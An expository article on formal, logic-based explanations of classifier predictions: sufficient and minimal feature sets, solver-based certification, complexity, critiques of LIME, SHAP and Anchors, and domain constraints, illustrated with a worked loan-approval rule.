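# Explaining a single prediction from the model itself, and what such an explanation can guarantee

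## What it means for part of an input to be enough for a prediction

A classifier is a program that reads a description of a case and assigns the case to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might assign a loan application to "approve" or "decline", or an image of a handwritten digit to one of ten numerals. Explainable AI is the field that tries to give people reasons for such answers. Since about 2018, some of its researchers, mostly with backgrounds in logic and automated reasoning, have worked on a narrow version of this problem under the name logic-based or formal explainability. They look for a part of the input that was enough for the answer, meaning that the classifier would have given the same class whatever the rest of the input had been. They prove this about the classifier itself, rather than about a simpler model fitted to its answers.

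### The classifier as a function

The definition requires only that a classifier always give the same input the same class. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, gives the example of a small medical classifier that uses the results of three tests to compute the probability that a patient is pregnant, and answers "yes" when that probability is at least 0.90. Although the classifier computes a probability, its behavior can be fully described by a table that lists a yes or a no for each of the eight possible combinations of test results. A neural network is also a function from inputs to classes, though its table would be far too long to write out.

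The entries of an input are its features, and each feature i has a set Dᵢ of permitted values. The input space F = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₘ contains every combination of permitted values for m features. Twenty yes/no features give more than a million inputs, and a single real-valued feature gives infinitely many. The classifier is a function κ that assigns a class to each point in F. An explanation concerns one point v = (v₁, …, vₘ), called the explained input, and its class κ(v).

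A toy loan rule is small enough to check by hand. It has four yes/no features: A (the applicant has no arrears), I (a sufficient income), S (savings) and G (a guarantor). The rule approves an application if A holds and, in addition, either I holds or both S and G do:

approve = A ∧ (I ∨ (S ∧ G))

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Of the sixteen possible applications the rule approves five. Take the applicant for whom all four features are true. The rule approves her, and she asks which of her features were enough.

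### The sufficiency condition

Pick a set X of features. To fix a feature is to hold it at its value in the explained input; to free it is to let it take any permitted value. The set X is sufficient if, with the features in X fixed and all others free, the class never changes:

for every x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

The chosen features are enough for the prediction if every input that has the same values for those features as the explained input gets the same class. Marques-Silva (2026) gives the condition in essentially this form in *Trustable Explainable AI*, an overview of the field.

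The condition must hold for every input that shares the fixed values, regardless of how typical that input is. It involves no sampling, and a single counterexample refutes it, even one that would never occur in practice. Weaker versions cover only inputs near the explained one, or require only a high probability that the prediction stays the same. Whether a set of features is sufficient also depends on their values. An applicant with arrears is declined whatever else is true of her, so the set {A} is sufficient for her. It is not sufficient for the approved applicant, because a clean record alone is not enough to get a loan.

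Her case has sixteen subsets to test, and each test takes only one evaluation of the rule because changing a feature from false to true never turns an approval into a decline. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, call classifiers with this property monotone. Among the applications that agree with hers on X, the least favourable is the one in which every feature outside X is false. If the rule approves that application, it approves the rest.

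| Features fixed at "true" | Applications that agree | Decision with all freed features false | Sufficient? | Can a feature be dropped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | decline | no | |
| {A} | 8 | decline | no | |
| {I}, {S} or {G} | 8 each | decline | no | |
| {A, I} | 4 | approve | yes | no |
| {A, S} or {A, G} | 4 each | decline | no | |
| {I, S}, {I, G} or {S, G} | 4 each | decline | no | |
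| {A, I, S} or {A, I, G} | 2 each | approve | yes | yes, S or G |
| {A, S, G} | 2 | approve | yes | no |
| {I, S, G} | 2 | decline | no | |
| {A, I, S, G} | 1 | approve | yes | yes, for instance I |

Five subsets are sufficient, and all but {A, I} and {A, S, G} contain at least one unnecessary feature. With {A, I} fixed, the applicant could lose her savings and her guarantor and still get the loan. With {A, S, G} fixed, she could lose her income and still get it, but if any one of those three features is also allowed to change, some application that matches hers on the remaining two is declined. These two sets are her minimal explanations, which are sufficient sets from which no feature can be removed without breaking the guarantee.

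### Why a larger set is always sufficient too

In the table, every set that contains {A, I} is sufficient. For any classifier, adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. Fixing another feature can only remove inputs from the collection the condition covers, so if all the inputs had the same class before, the remaining ones still do. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) state the underlying identity in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*: the inputs that agree with v on both of two feature sets are exactly those that agree with it on their union.

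The full set of features is always sufficient, because fixing every feature leaves only the input being explained, and the model's prediction for that input is already known. But this set is useless as an explanation. For an application form, it would simply repeat the whole form. Sufficiency alone is therefore too weak a requirement, and nearly all work in the field adds some requirement that the set be small.

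The same property makes it quick to test whether a sufficient set is minimal. If removing any single feature makes the set insufficient, removing any group of features does too, because a sufficient subset would make every larger set containing it sufficient. Testing {A, S, G} therefore takes three checks instead of seven, and testing a set of thirty features takes thirty instead of more than a billion. This argument depends on the guarantee being absolute, because under a probabilistic guarantee, fixing an extra feature can make the class less certain.

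### Minimal is not the same as smallest

Both {A, I} and {A, S, G} are minimal, but only {A, I} is a smallest explanation, meaning a sufficient set with the fewest features possible. Every smallest explanation is minimal, because otherwise dropping a feature would give a smaller sufficient set. But a minimal explanation can be much larger than a smallest one. *ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier that accepts an input if its first n features are all true or its last p features are all true. When every feature is true, the only minimal explanations are the first n features and the last p. If n is 2 and p is 1,000, a program guaranteed only to find a minimal explanation may return the one with 1,000 features instead of the one with two.

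Shih and colleagues introduce their explanations as the "smallest subset of features" that makes the others irrelevant, but their formal definition requires only that no proper subset of the explanation is also enough. Their example, a university admissions classifier, shows that they meant the weaker requirement. The classifier has four features: work experience, a first-time application, a passed entrance exam and a good grade average. For an applicant with all four, they list three explanations: work experience and good grades; work experience, a first application and the exam; and a first application, the exam and good grades. The second and third are longer than the first, but no feature can be dropped from either.

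On real data, a single prediction can have many minimal explanations. Shih and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell Republican from Democratic members of the US House of Representatives by their positions on sixteen votes. For one Republican it had thirty minimal explanations, the two shortest with nine votes each. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, trained four neural networks on the same data and explained their predictions for the same man. These minimal explanations had between three and five votes. They suggest that neural networks may generalise better, which is possible, but shorter explanations don't establish it because they only describe how the classifier behaves. A set of three votes means that, once those three are fixed, this network assigns him to the same party whatever his positions on the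 other thirteen. It does not show whether the network should disregard those thirteen votes.

### Local in origin, general in reach

Explanations of single predictions are usually called "local", but this kind is only partly local. The search starts from one input and can fix only that input's own values, but the resulting guarantee covers every input that shares them. For the loan applicant, {A, I} covers four applications, hers and three others, and anyone who files one of those three can use the same explanation without a new computation. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) state in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, as a proposition, that if the decisions on two inputs share such an explanation, the decisions are equal. Marques-Silva prefers the word "localized" for explanations that start from one instance but hold globally.

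*A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) treats the implication "no arrears and a sufficient income, therefore approval" as a global property of the classifier, true or false without reference to any applicant. The implication explains a particular applicant's approval because she also has no arrears and a sufficient income.

The guarantee can cover surprisingly many inputs. Darwiche describes a neural network that distinguishes images of the digits 0 and 1, each 16 by 16 pixels. The network correctly classified one image as a 0, and one minimal explanation of that answer consists of three white pixels. The network classifies any image with those three pixels white as a 0, whatever the other 253 pixels look like. This explanation is disappointing for a reader who expected to learn what the network has learned about the shape of a 0, but very informative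 for someone who wants to know whether the network can be fooled.

The guarantee covers only inputs that share the fixed values. Other inputs may get another class, or the same class for other reasons. Darwiche and Hirth give the example of an admissions rule that admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and have at least one of a previous application, good grades, or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are poor. Susan passed the exam and has good grades, but she is a first-time applicant without work experience. The rule admits both of them, but the two decisions have no explanation in common. A set of features can therefore be enough for a prediction without being required for it. Finding the features whose change could reverse a decision is a different task, and those features form a contrastive explanation.

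*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines a global sufficient reason as a single set of features that is sufficient for every input when fixed at that input's values. Such a set tends to include nearly every feature. For the loan rule it needs all four, because the decision depends on each of them for some applicant. For an applicant with no arrears, no income and a guarantor, for instance, the decision depends on savings.

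### Two origins and too many names

The concept has two independent origins. Shih and colleagues came to it through Bayesian networks, graphical models that compute probabilities from evidence. A Bayesian network used as a classifier compares a probability with a threshold, so its output is a yes/no function of the features. They compiled that function into a decision diagram, a compact graph that a program can query efficiently, and computed the explanations from it. They borrowed the definition of an explanation from the theory of Boolean (yes/no) functions, which uses the term "prime implicant". An implicant is a combination of feature values that forces the function's output, and it is prime if removing any value would mean the rest no longer force that output. A prime-implicant explanation is a prime implicant whose values all match the input being explained.

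Ignatiev and colleagues started from abduction, which means reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it. Here the observation is the prediction, the background theory is the classifier written as constraints, and the available hypotheses are the facts "feature i has value vᵢ". An explanation is a subset of these facts that, together with the theory, entails the prediction. They skipped compiling the classifier into a diagram, which can be enormous, and used general-purpose solvers to compute each explanation directly. The method therefore works with any classifier a solver can take as input, and they tested it on neural networks.

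Marques-Silva confirms in his overview that the two definitions are equivalent. Both require that the set guarantee the prediction and contain nothing superfluous. They came with different methods and different terms, and the terminology has never been standardized.

| Concept | Names in the literature |
|---|---|
| Sufficient set | weak abductive explanation (WAXp, wAXp or weak AXp); sometimes sufficient reason |
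| Minimal explanation | abductive explanation (AXp); prime-implicant explanation (PI-explanation); sufficient reason; minimal sufficient reason; subset-minimal explanation |
| Smallest explanation | minimum or minimum-size abductive explanation; cardinality-minimal explanation; minimum sufficient reason |

The term "sufficient reason" is used in two ways. Darwiche and Hirth, who adopted it in place of "PI-explanation", use it for a minimal sufficient set, while Bassan and colleagues use it for any sufficient set, minimal or not. Arenas and colleagues record both usages. Readers therefore need to check the definition in a paper or a tool's documentation before concluding that every feature in the set is needed.

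### Solvers, and what "NP-hard" means

The loan rule took sixteen evaluations. A classifier with a hundred yes/no features has about 10³⁰ inputs, which is too many to evaluate one by one. A program has to reason about them collectively, usually with a solver.

A SAT solver takes a formula built from yes/no variables with "and", "or" and "not", and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the same for formulas that may also contain statements about numbers, such as "income is above 3,000 or debt is zero". A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver takes a system of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. It finds a solution, or the best solution by a given measure, or determines that none exists.

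To learn whether a set is sufficient, one asks the solver for a counterexample: an input that agrees with the explained one on the set and yet gets a different class. For {A, S} in the loan rule the formula is

A ∧ S ∧ ¬(A ∧ (I ∨ (S ∧ G)))

where ¬ means "not". The solver answers with I and G both false, an applicant with a clean record and savings but neither income nor guarantor, whom the rule declines. The set is not sufficient, and the reason is there to inspect. For {A, I} the formula begins A ∧ I ∧ ¬(A ∧ (I ∨ …)), which contradicts itself. The solver reports that no solution exists, and that report is the guarantee.

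Complexity theory measures how hard such questions are by how the number of computing steps grows with the size of the problem. A yes/no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" comes with a certificate that a computer can check quickly, in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the problem's size. SAT is in NP because a computer can check the proposed values by plugging them into the formula. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem or proved that none exists. Papers on explanation often count calls to an "NP oracle", an imaginary device that answers any question in NP in one step. In practice, a SAT solver takes the place of the oracle and needs time to answer each question.

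A counterexample is a short proof that part of an input is not sufficient, so the sufficiency check belongs to co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that the check is as hard as any problem in co-NP for neural networks with several layers, but fast for decision trees. It also proves that finding a smallest explanation is NP-hard even for a decision tree, although finding a minimal one takes only polynomial time. The gap remains even with an oracle. According to Ignatiev and colleagues, a minimal explanation takes about one solver call per feature, while a smallest one may take exponentially many in the worst case.

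All of these results concern the worst case. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) argues that NP-hard problems can be tractable in practice, contrary to a widespread belief. He points to the simplex algorithm for linear programming, which takes exponential time on contrived inputs but almost never on real ones. He helped build modern SAT solvers, so he has some stake in the argument, but results for ensembles of decision trees support him. Finding even one minimal explanation for these ensembles is hard in theory, yet solvers now explain fairly complex ones. For neural networks, however, his 2026 overview reports no observable improvement since the first experiments in 2019 in finding explanations whose guarantee covers the whole input space.

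## Explaining the model or explaining a surrogate

To use a solver, one has to write the whole classifier as constraints, including every split of every tree or every weight of a network. Most people who explain predictions never do this. They send inputs to the classifier, record the classes it returns, and build the explanation from those records. These methods are called model-agnostic because they don't look inside the classifier and so work with any kind of model. They usually explain a surrogate, which is a simpler model fitted to the records. A model-based explanation, by contrast, comes from reasoning over the classifier's own structure and parameters.

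This choice limits what an explanation can guarantee. Suppose a candidate set leaves thirty yes/no features free, so that more than a billion inputs match the explained one on the set. Someone who can only query the model would have to test all of these inputs to prove the set sufficient, since any untested input could get a different class. A solver that has the model can rule out every counterexample in one proof. Fewer queries are enough only if the person sending them already knows something about the model's structure. For the loan rule, one query per set was enough because the rule is monotone.

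### Four methods that work from queries

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations). To explain a prediction, LIME generates variants of the input, runs the classifier on each, and fits a linear model with few features to the predictions, giving more weight to variants close to the original. LIME treats features with large coefficients as important.

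A simplified fit to the loan rule, by least squares over all sixteen applications with equal weight, gives

score = −0.3125 + 0.625 A + 0.375 I + 0.125 S + 0.125 G

This is a very good surrogate. Approving every application that scores above one half reproduces the loan rule exactly. But an applicant still can't tell from the coefficients which of her features were enough for the decision. For the applicant with all four features, the two with the largest coefficients, A and I, form a sufficient set. They do not for an applicant with a clean record, savings and a guarantor but no income, because the rule declines three of the four applications that match hers on A and I. LIME's weighting would produce somewhat different coefficients for the two women, but no coefficient shows how many features have to be held fixed. The user gets a linear model that approximates the classifier near one input,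 and even that model varies with the random variants used to fit it. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies several sources of uncertainty in the fitting.

SHAP, published in 2017, also gives each feature a number. It derives the number from the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give the definition behind the tool. For a set X of fixed features, let a(X) be the classifier's average output over the inputs that agree with the explained one on X. With m features in total, feature i gets the score

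φᵢ = Σ [ |X|! (m − |X| − 1)! / m! ] × [ a(X ∪ {i}) − a(X) ]

where the sum runs over all sets X that do not contain i. Less formally: fix the features one after another in some order, note how far the average moves when feature i has its turn, and take the mean of that movement over all possible orders.

Take a loan applicant with no arrears and a sufficient income but neither savings nor a guarantor. Count approval as 1 and decline as 0, and treat all sixteen applications as equally likely. With nothing fixed, the average output is 5/16. Fixing her lack of savings first lowers it to 1/4, since approval now requires an income. Fixing it second, directly after her clean record, lowers it from 5/8 to 1/2. In any other position it changes nothing. Savings come first in six of the twenty-four orders, and second after the clean record in two, so the score for savings is

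(6 × (−1/16) + 2 × (−1/8)) / 24 ≈ −0.026

The guarantor gets the same score. The clean record gets about 0.391 and the income about 0.349. The four scores add up to 11/16, the distance from the average output to her own output of 1. Exact Shapley values guarantee that the scores add up in this way. The SHAP tool estimates them from samples, because exact computation is intractable for most models.

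Anchors, from 2018, returns an if-then rule over a set of features, so one can compare its output directly with a sufficient set. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) describes the search, which starts from an empty rule and adds conditions one at a time, keeping several promising rules as it goes. It estimates each rule's precision, which is the share of randomly generated inputs satisfying the rule that the model puts in the same class as the original input. A statistical procedure called a bandit algorithm directs the next queries to the rules where they are most informative. The user chooses a threshold, such as 95%, and the search looks for a rule whose precision exceeds it with high confidence.

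This guarantee is about a proportion of inputs generated in one particular way. Suppose a rule leaves ten yes/no features free, and exactly one of their 1,024 combinations changes the class. The rule's precision under uniform sampling is 99.9%, which passes almost any threshold, yet the features in the rule are not a sufficient set.

SIS (sufficient input subsets), introduced in 2019, masks features by replacing each with an uninformative value, such as a pixel's average brightness. At each step it masks the feature whose loss least reduces the classifier's confidence in the class. It then restores features, starting with the last ones it masked, until the confidence is back above a chosen threshold. The restored features are the explanation. The user knows that the classifier still gives the class with that confidence when all other features are masked, but this tests only one of the inputs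 that share the restored features. For the loan rule, masking with "false" would make this one test a proof that the class holds for all those inputs, because "false" is the least favourable value of every feature. For a network that classifies images, usually no pixel value is least favourable everywhere.

### How often the returned sets are sufficient

Anchors and SIS both return sets of features, so a verifier can test them. A verifier is a program that proves a property of a neural network for every input in a region, finds a counterexample, or gives up. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) ran both methods on 100 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They used a distance-restricted version of sufficiency, in which the freed pixels may change only slightly from their original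 values, by at most 0.01 for MNIST and GTSRB and 0.001 for CIFAR-10, on a brightness scale that typically runs from 0 to 1. For comparison, they also used the verifier to compute explanations, both directly on the original network and with their own method, which runs much of the computation on smaller stand-in networks.

| Method | MNIST: sufficient, time | CIFAR-10: sufficient, time | GTSRB: sufficient, time |
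|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25%, 0.56 s | 3%, 1.17 s | 17%, 0.14 s |
| SIS | 22%, 323 s | 0%, 554 s | 6%, 95 s |
| Verifier, original network | 100%, 208 s | 100%, 1,838 s | 100%, 23,504 s |
| Verifier, stand-in networks | 100%, 122 s | 100%, 1,181 s | 100%, 10,235 s |

The test was lenient. A change of 0.01 in a pixel is invisible to most people, and a set that fails under such changes also fails when the freed pixels can take any value. The heuristics may still have done better than their pass rates suggest, because the verifier's bounds on the network's outputs can be too loose. Some of the sets it did not certify may be sufficient, so the pass rates are best read as minimums. I doubt this explains most of the failures, but the published percentages do not show whether it does.

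The heuristic methods were not consistently faster than the verified ones. Anchors took about a second or less everywhere, while the better of the two verified methods averaged nearly three hours per traffic sign. But SIS was slower on MNIST than both verified methods, and 78% of its sets there failed the test.

Earlier tests used decision trees. In 2019 researchers checked Anchors on boosted trees, which add up the scores of many decision trees to make a prediction. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, summarises the results for five data sets. A solver looked for an input that satisfied the Anchors rule but that the model assigned to a different class. On one lending data set, 97.0% of the rules were minimal explanations. The figure was 17.9% on census income data, 13.9% on the COMPAS reoffending data, and 0.1% on German credit data. Almost all the other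 rules were insufficient, and only a few were sufficient but included an unnecessary feature. LIME and SHAP did similarly badly when the researchers treated their top-ranked features as a set.

These tests allow every combination of feature values, including impossible ones such as a pregnant man, and a counterexample that could never occur matters little. Marques-Silva concedes this and reports that later tests, which took account of constraints inferred from the data, had less negative results on average. Also in 2019, researchers measured how common counterexamples are by using model counting, in which a program counts the solutions of a formula instead of finding just one. They found a significant chance that the model assigns an input matching an Anchors rule a different class from the one the rule gives, so the failures were not all isolated cases.

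More recent measurements agree. Koriche and colleagues trained neural networks on 25 tabular data sets, explained 100 predictions for each, and drew random inputs that matched the explanations. With Anchors, the average share of these inputs that got a different class ran from 28% to 97%, depending on the data set. This was partly because the rule that Anchors returned sometimes predicted a different class than the classifier had. The random inputs were also drawn uniformly from all combinations of yes/no values, which is not how Anchors generates its own samples. The experiment therefore does not show that Anchors missed its precision threshold under its own sampling distribution, but it does show that high precision under one distribution implies little about precision under another.

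Whether this is a fault in Anchors depends on how people describe its output. The threshold is accurate as a statistical claim, but the definition that Marques-Silva quotes from the Anchors paper requires that "changes to the rest of the feature values" do not matter. A reader who takes that definition literally will be wrong about most of the rules in these tests.

### What a Shapley value measures

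SHAP raises a different problem, because it returns scores without identifying a sufficient set of features. For the earlier applicant with a clean record and an income but no savings or guarantor, the only minimal explanation is {A, I}, yet savings and guarantor each have a score of −0.026.

Such small scores would mislead few people. Since 2023 Huang and Marques-Silva have published much stronger cases. One of them, which Marques-Silva also presents, is a function of four yes/no features that outputs 1 when the fourth feature is true and exactly two of the first three are. When all four are true, it outputs 0. Fixing the first three features guarantees that output, and this is the only minimal explanation. Those three features score −0.12 each. The fourth feature is not in the explanation, yet its score of 0.17 is the largest in magnitude.

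A feature can also get a score of zero while deciding the prediction alone. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a conference talk, gives an example that Létoffé devised. A model with two yes/no features outputs 1 whenever the first is true. When the first is false, it outputs 1 − 6α or 1 + 2α, depending on whether the second is false or true, for any number α other than zero. Both features are true in the explained input, so the output is 1, and the first feature is sufficient for it. The averages are:

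| Features fixed | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 1 − α |
| first | 1 |
| second | 1 + α |
| both | 1 |

Fixing the first feature before the second raises the average by α, and fixing it afterwards lowers the average by α. These changes cancel, so the first feature scores zero. The second scores α, which can be as large as one likes. Létoffé and colleagues report that the same thing happens in models whose output changes continuously, so the result does not depend on abrupt jumps.

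Marques-Silva measures how common this is by checking all 65,536 yes/no functions of four yes/no features. A feature is irrelevant to a prediction if no minimal explanation contains it. For 99.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature has a nonzero score on at least one input. For 61.7%, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in absolute size, and for 1.9% it outranks every other feature. These figures count a function if even one of its sixteen inputs shows the problem, so they make the problem look more common than it is. Counted by input, an irrelevant feature ranks first in 1,664 of about a million cases, or 0.16%, and outranks some relevant feature in at most one case in ten. The count proves that the conflict is real and that mild forms of it are normal, but it doesn't show how often the conflict occurs in practice, because hardly any of these functions resemble a classifier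 that somebody would train.

A defender of SHAP could reply that the scores correctly measure an average contribution. If all we know about an applicant is that she has no savings, she is less likely to get a loan. In the function with four features, making the fourth one true doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, and its positive score reflects that. On this view, the critics have judged SHAP by a standard it was not designed to meet. Létoffé and colleagues define "misleading" as disagreement with relevance to minimal explanations, so part of their conclusion follows from their definition.

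I think the reply answers the charge that the scores are wrong but doesn't justify how people use them. Someone who sees a zero next to a feature will conclude that the feature had no influence. In Létoffé's example that is false even if influence is measured by averages, since the feature moved the average both times, in opposite directions. The scores are also a problem when the classes are not quantities. Marques-Silva shows two decision trees that differ only in the numbers attached to two of their classes, 4 and 7 in one tree and 2 and 3 in the other. The input being explained belongs to neither of those classes and has the same minimal explanation in both trees, yet the score of its one decisive feature is 0 in the first tree and 0.278 in the second.

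Another defence of SHAP is that it is useful. Létoffé and colleagues quote researchers who acknowledge its limitations but cite its "demonstrated effectiveness" and its part in discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity doesn't establish rigour, and they want the main conclusions of such work reassessed. That demand is reasonable where the scores were the evidence, but I think it goes too far as a general rule, because a researcher who used the scores to pick a hypothesis and then tested it in a laboratory no longer depends on them.

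The critics propose keeping Shapley's formula but replacing the average. They first used the probability that the class stays the same, which removed the dependence on class numbers but not the conflicts for yes/no classifiers. They now recommend a function a(X) that is 1 if X is a sufficient set and 0 otherwise. A feature's score is then the share of orders in which fixing it completes a sufficient set, and it is zero exactly when no minimal explanation contains the feature. For the applicant with only a clean record and an income, those two features score 1/2 each and the others zero. For the applicant with all four features, whose minimal explanations are {A, I} and {A, S, G}, the clean record scores 7/12, the income 1/4, and savings and guarantor 1/12 each. This is a sensible way to condense several minimal explanations into one ranking.

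However, it takes a lot of computation, because every step in every order needs a sufficiency check. nuSHAP, the tool that Létoffé and colleagues describe, draws orders at random, and for complex models it checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. They gave nuSHAP and SHAP the same sample and compared their top five features on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (same ranking). The mean was 0.84 for a decision tree on a small data set about iris flowers, about 0.2 for several larger data sets, and 0 for a network on MNIST. They conclude that the rankings have essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the iris data but fair for the larger sets. The comparison shows that the tools differ, but it can't show that nuSHAP ranks features correctly for the model, because its scores there describe the sample.

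### Explanations that are exact for a sample

Checking an explanation against a sample is now a method in its own right. It takes a list of inputs with the classes the model gave them, such as the training data or the answers to a batch of queries, and applies the sufficiency condition to that list instead of the whole input space. It uses no surrogate or statistical estimate, and its result is exact, but only for the sample.

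Suppose the bank's records hold four applications, each written as its values for A, I, S and G in that order. The bank approved 1111 and 1011 and declined 0100 and 0011. The applicant with all four features asks for an explanation. Her application differs from 0100 on A, S and G, and from 0011 on A and I. A set of features is sufficient for the sample if it contains at least one feature from each list, because it then excludes both declined applications. The minimal sets are {A}, {I, S} and {I, G}.

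None of the three is sufficient for the loan rule. The rule declines 1000, an applicant with only a clean record, and 0111, which matches hers on I, S and G. The error is always to accept an insufficient set, never to reject a sufficient one, because a set that is sufficient for the model is sufficient for every sample of its answers. A small sample contains few counterexamples, so sets that are too small can appear sufficient.

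Marques-Silva notes, however, that the sample yields at most one list of differences for each row, so a program can find a minimal explanation in polynomial time for any model. Only finding a smallest one remains NP-hard. Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez developed the approach in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2025).

Small samples can also produce explanations that contradict one another. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, found that sampling greatly reduces the worst-case computation but loses a desirable kind of global coherence among all the explanations a method may return. In the bank's four records, for example, the absence of savings is sufficient for the refusal of application 0100, since no other recorded applicant lacks them. So the bank could tell one person that a clean record is enough for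 approval and another that a lack of savings is enough for a refusal. An applicant with a clean record and no savings fits both explanations. Explanations that are sufficient over the whole input space cannot conflict in this way, because the model would have to assign such an applicant two classes at once.

A larger sample reduces these problems without removing them. Koriche and colleagues worked out what a given number of queries can buy. Their method looks for a rule with at most k conditions that best reproduces the model's answers on the sample, and they bound the probability that an input matching the rule gets another class. With d yes/no features, it takes about

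(2/ε²) × (k ln d + ln(2/δ))

queries to bring that error, with probability 1 − δ, within ε of the lowest loss that any such rule can achieve as an imitation of the model. For five conditions, sixty features and both ε and δ at 0.05, this comes to about 19,300 queries, which is affordable. But the bound holds on average over the inputs one might want to explain. They point out that it doesn't hold for each input, so the person who asked about her own loan may be one of the unlucky ones.

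### When queries are the better choice

For many purposes a proof is not worth the time it takes to compute, and for some it is impossible to get. Someone outside the company that runs a classifier usually has no access to its parameters. The company may have good reasons to withhold them, since Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the details of a model can reveal sensitive information. Some models are too large for any current solver or verifier, and some contain components that nobody has translated into constraints. LIME, SHAP and Anchors work in all these cases. A developer who wants to quickly check hundreds of predictions for signs that a model relies on something irrelevant will learn more from hundreds of rough explanations than from one certified explanation that took three hours. *Why Should I Trust You?* reports that non-experts used LIME successfully to improve a bad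 text classifier.

Model-agnostic methods also let the user control the length of an explanation. Koriche and colleagues object that even the smallest sufficient set may contain more features than a person can keep in mind, a limit psychologists often put at about seven. This objection is strong for images. With a limit of 100 seconds per image, the verified sets that Bassan and colleagues computed for MNIST still contained 204 of 784 pixels on average, which is too many for a person to read as a reason. But if 204 pixels are needed, a rule with five conditions is short because it leaves out something that can change the prediction.

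Query access is also more useful for refuting an explanation than for proving one. An applicant's lawyer who can only submit test applications cannot prove that a set of features was enough for the decision, unless very few possible applications have those features. But if the bank claims that a clean record was enough for approval, the lawyer can refute this with one declined application that has a clean record.

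Someone who has the model's parameters can combine the approaches. Anchors proposes a set in about a second, and a solver or verifier then checks it. If the check succeeds, the user has a proven sufficient set after a single call, whereas a search from scratch takes about one call per feature. At the rates Bassan and colleagues measured, this would work for about a quarter of the MNIST digits and almost never for the CIFAR-10 photographs.

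## Deciding what the guarantee covers

When a solver certifies a set of features, it proves one exact statement, which someone has to choose beforehand. The original sufficiency condition is demanding because it allows no exceptions, even for absurd inputs. A user can relax every part of it. The guarantee can leave out inputs that never occur, or cover only inputs close to the explained one. It can allow a range of values instead of a single value, or describe what happens inside the model instead of the input. It can also apply to something other than the class, such as the model's confidence. Depending on these choices, the same prediction by the same model can have an explanation with no features or one with dozens, each with a valid proof.

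### Leaving out impossible inputs

Many combinations in the input space can never occur. If a program stores the month as twelve yes/no features, only 12 of their 4,096 combinations describe a month. A domain constraint is a condition that every real input satisfies, such as "exactly one of the twelve is true". If C is the set of inputs that satisfy all known constraints, the sufficiency condition becomes

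for every x in C: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

Suppose the bank records an applicant's income as sufficient only if she has no arrears, so that I implies A. This rules out four of the sixteen applications, those with both sufficient income and arrears. For the applicant with all four features, {I} alone is now sufficient, because every possible applicant with sufficient income also has no arrears, so the rule approves her. {A, I} is still sufficient but no longer minimal, because A can be dropped. {A, S, G} is still minimal.

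The shorter explanation covers the same four applications as {A, I}. It leaves out only what the constraint already implies, so a reader who doesn't know the constraint can't see why an income is enough.

Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, worked out the theory for yes/no classifiers. They treat the classifier as a partial function, one that has no value outside C, so its answers to impossible inputs cannot affect the explanation. They prove that every minimal explanation found without constraints contains one that is minimal with them. Adding constraints therefore never lengthens the shortest explanation. They also show that existing programs can compute the new explanations. For an approval, one replaces the classifier's formula with "if the constraint holds, then approve", which for the loan rule is

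(I → A) → (A ∧ (I ∨ (S ∧ G)))

where → means "implies". This formula counts impossible applications as approved, so they can never serve as counterexamples. Counting them as declined looks just as natural, but it gives explanations that are never shorter and often longer, because the fixed features then have to exclude every impossible input as well.

*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, includes a decision tree that Gorji and Rubin trained on 6,945 patients from a trial of corticosteroids after head injury. The tree predicts whether a patient will have a favourable outcome. They stored age as seven yes/no features, one per age group, and encoded other categorical variables the same way. For one patient, the path through the tree tests five conditions. Without constraints, four of them are enough to guarantee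 the prediction: the patient is not in age group 6, is not in age group 7, and has particular values for motor response and pupils. With the constraint that everyone belongs to exactly one age group, a three-condition explanation also works: age group 1 and the same two clinical values. When they counted impossible records as unfavourable outcomes, the only explanation was a long list of conditions, including some stating that the patient did not belong to a particular category.

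The explanation with three conditions is shorter but less general, because it covers only age group 1, while the one with four conditions covers groups 1 to 5. Both use the same three original variables: age, motor response and pupils. The number of conditions can therefore depend more on how someone encoded the data than on the model.

### Learning constraints from data

Experts can write down some constraints, but few will list all the regularities in a table with dozens of columns. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extract them automatically in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*. They delete the class column, treat each remaining feature in turn as the class, and use a solver to list minimal if-then rules that hold without exception in the training data. In census income data, for example, everyone whose relationship is "husband" is married. They applied this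 to 62 versions of 24 public data sets and found about 2,000 rules per version, usually within 30 seconds.

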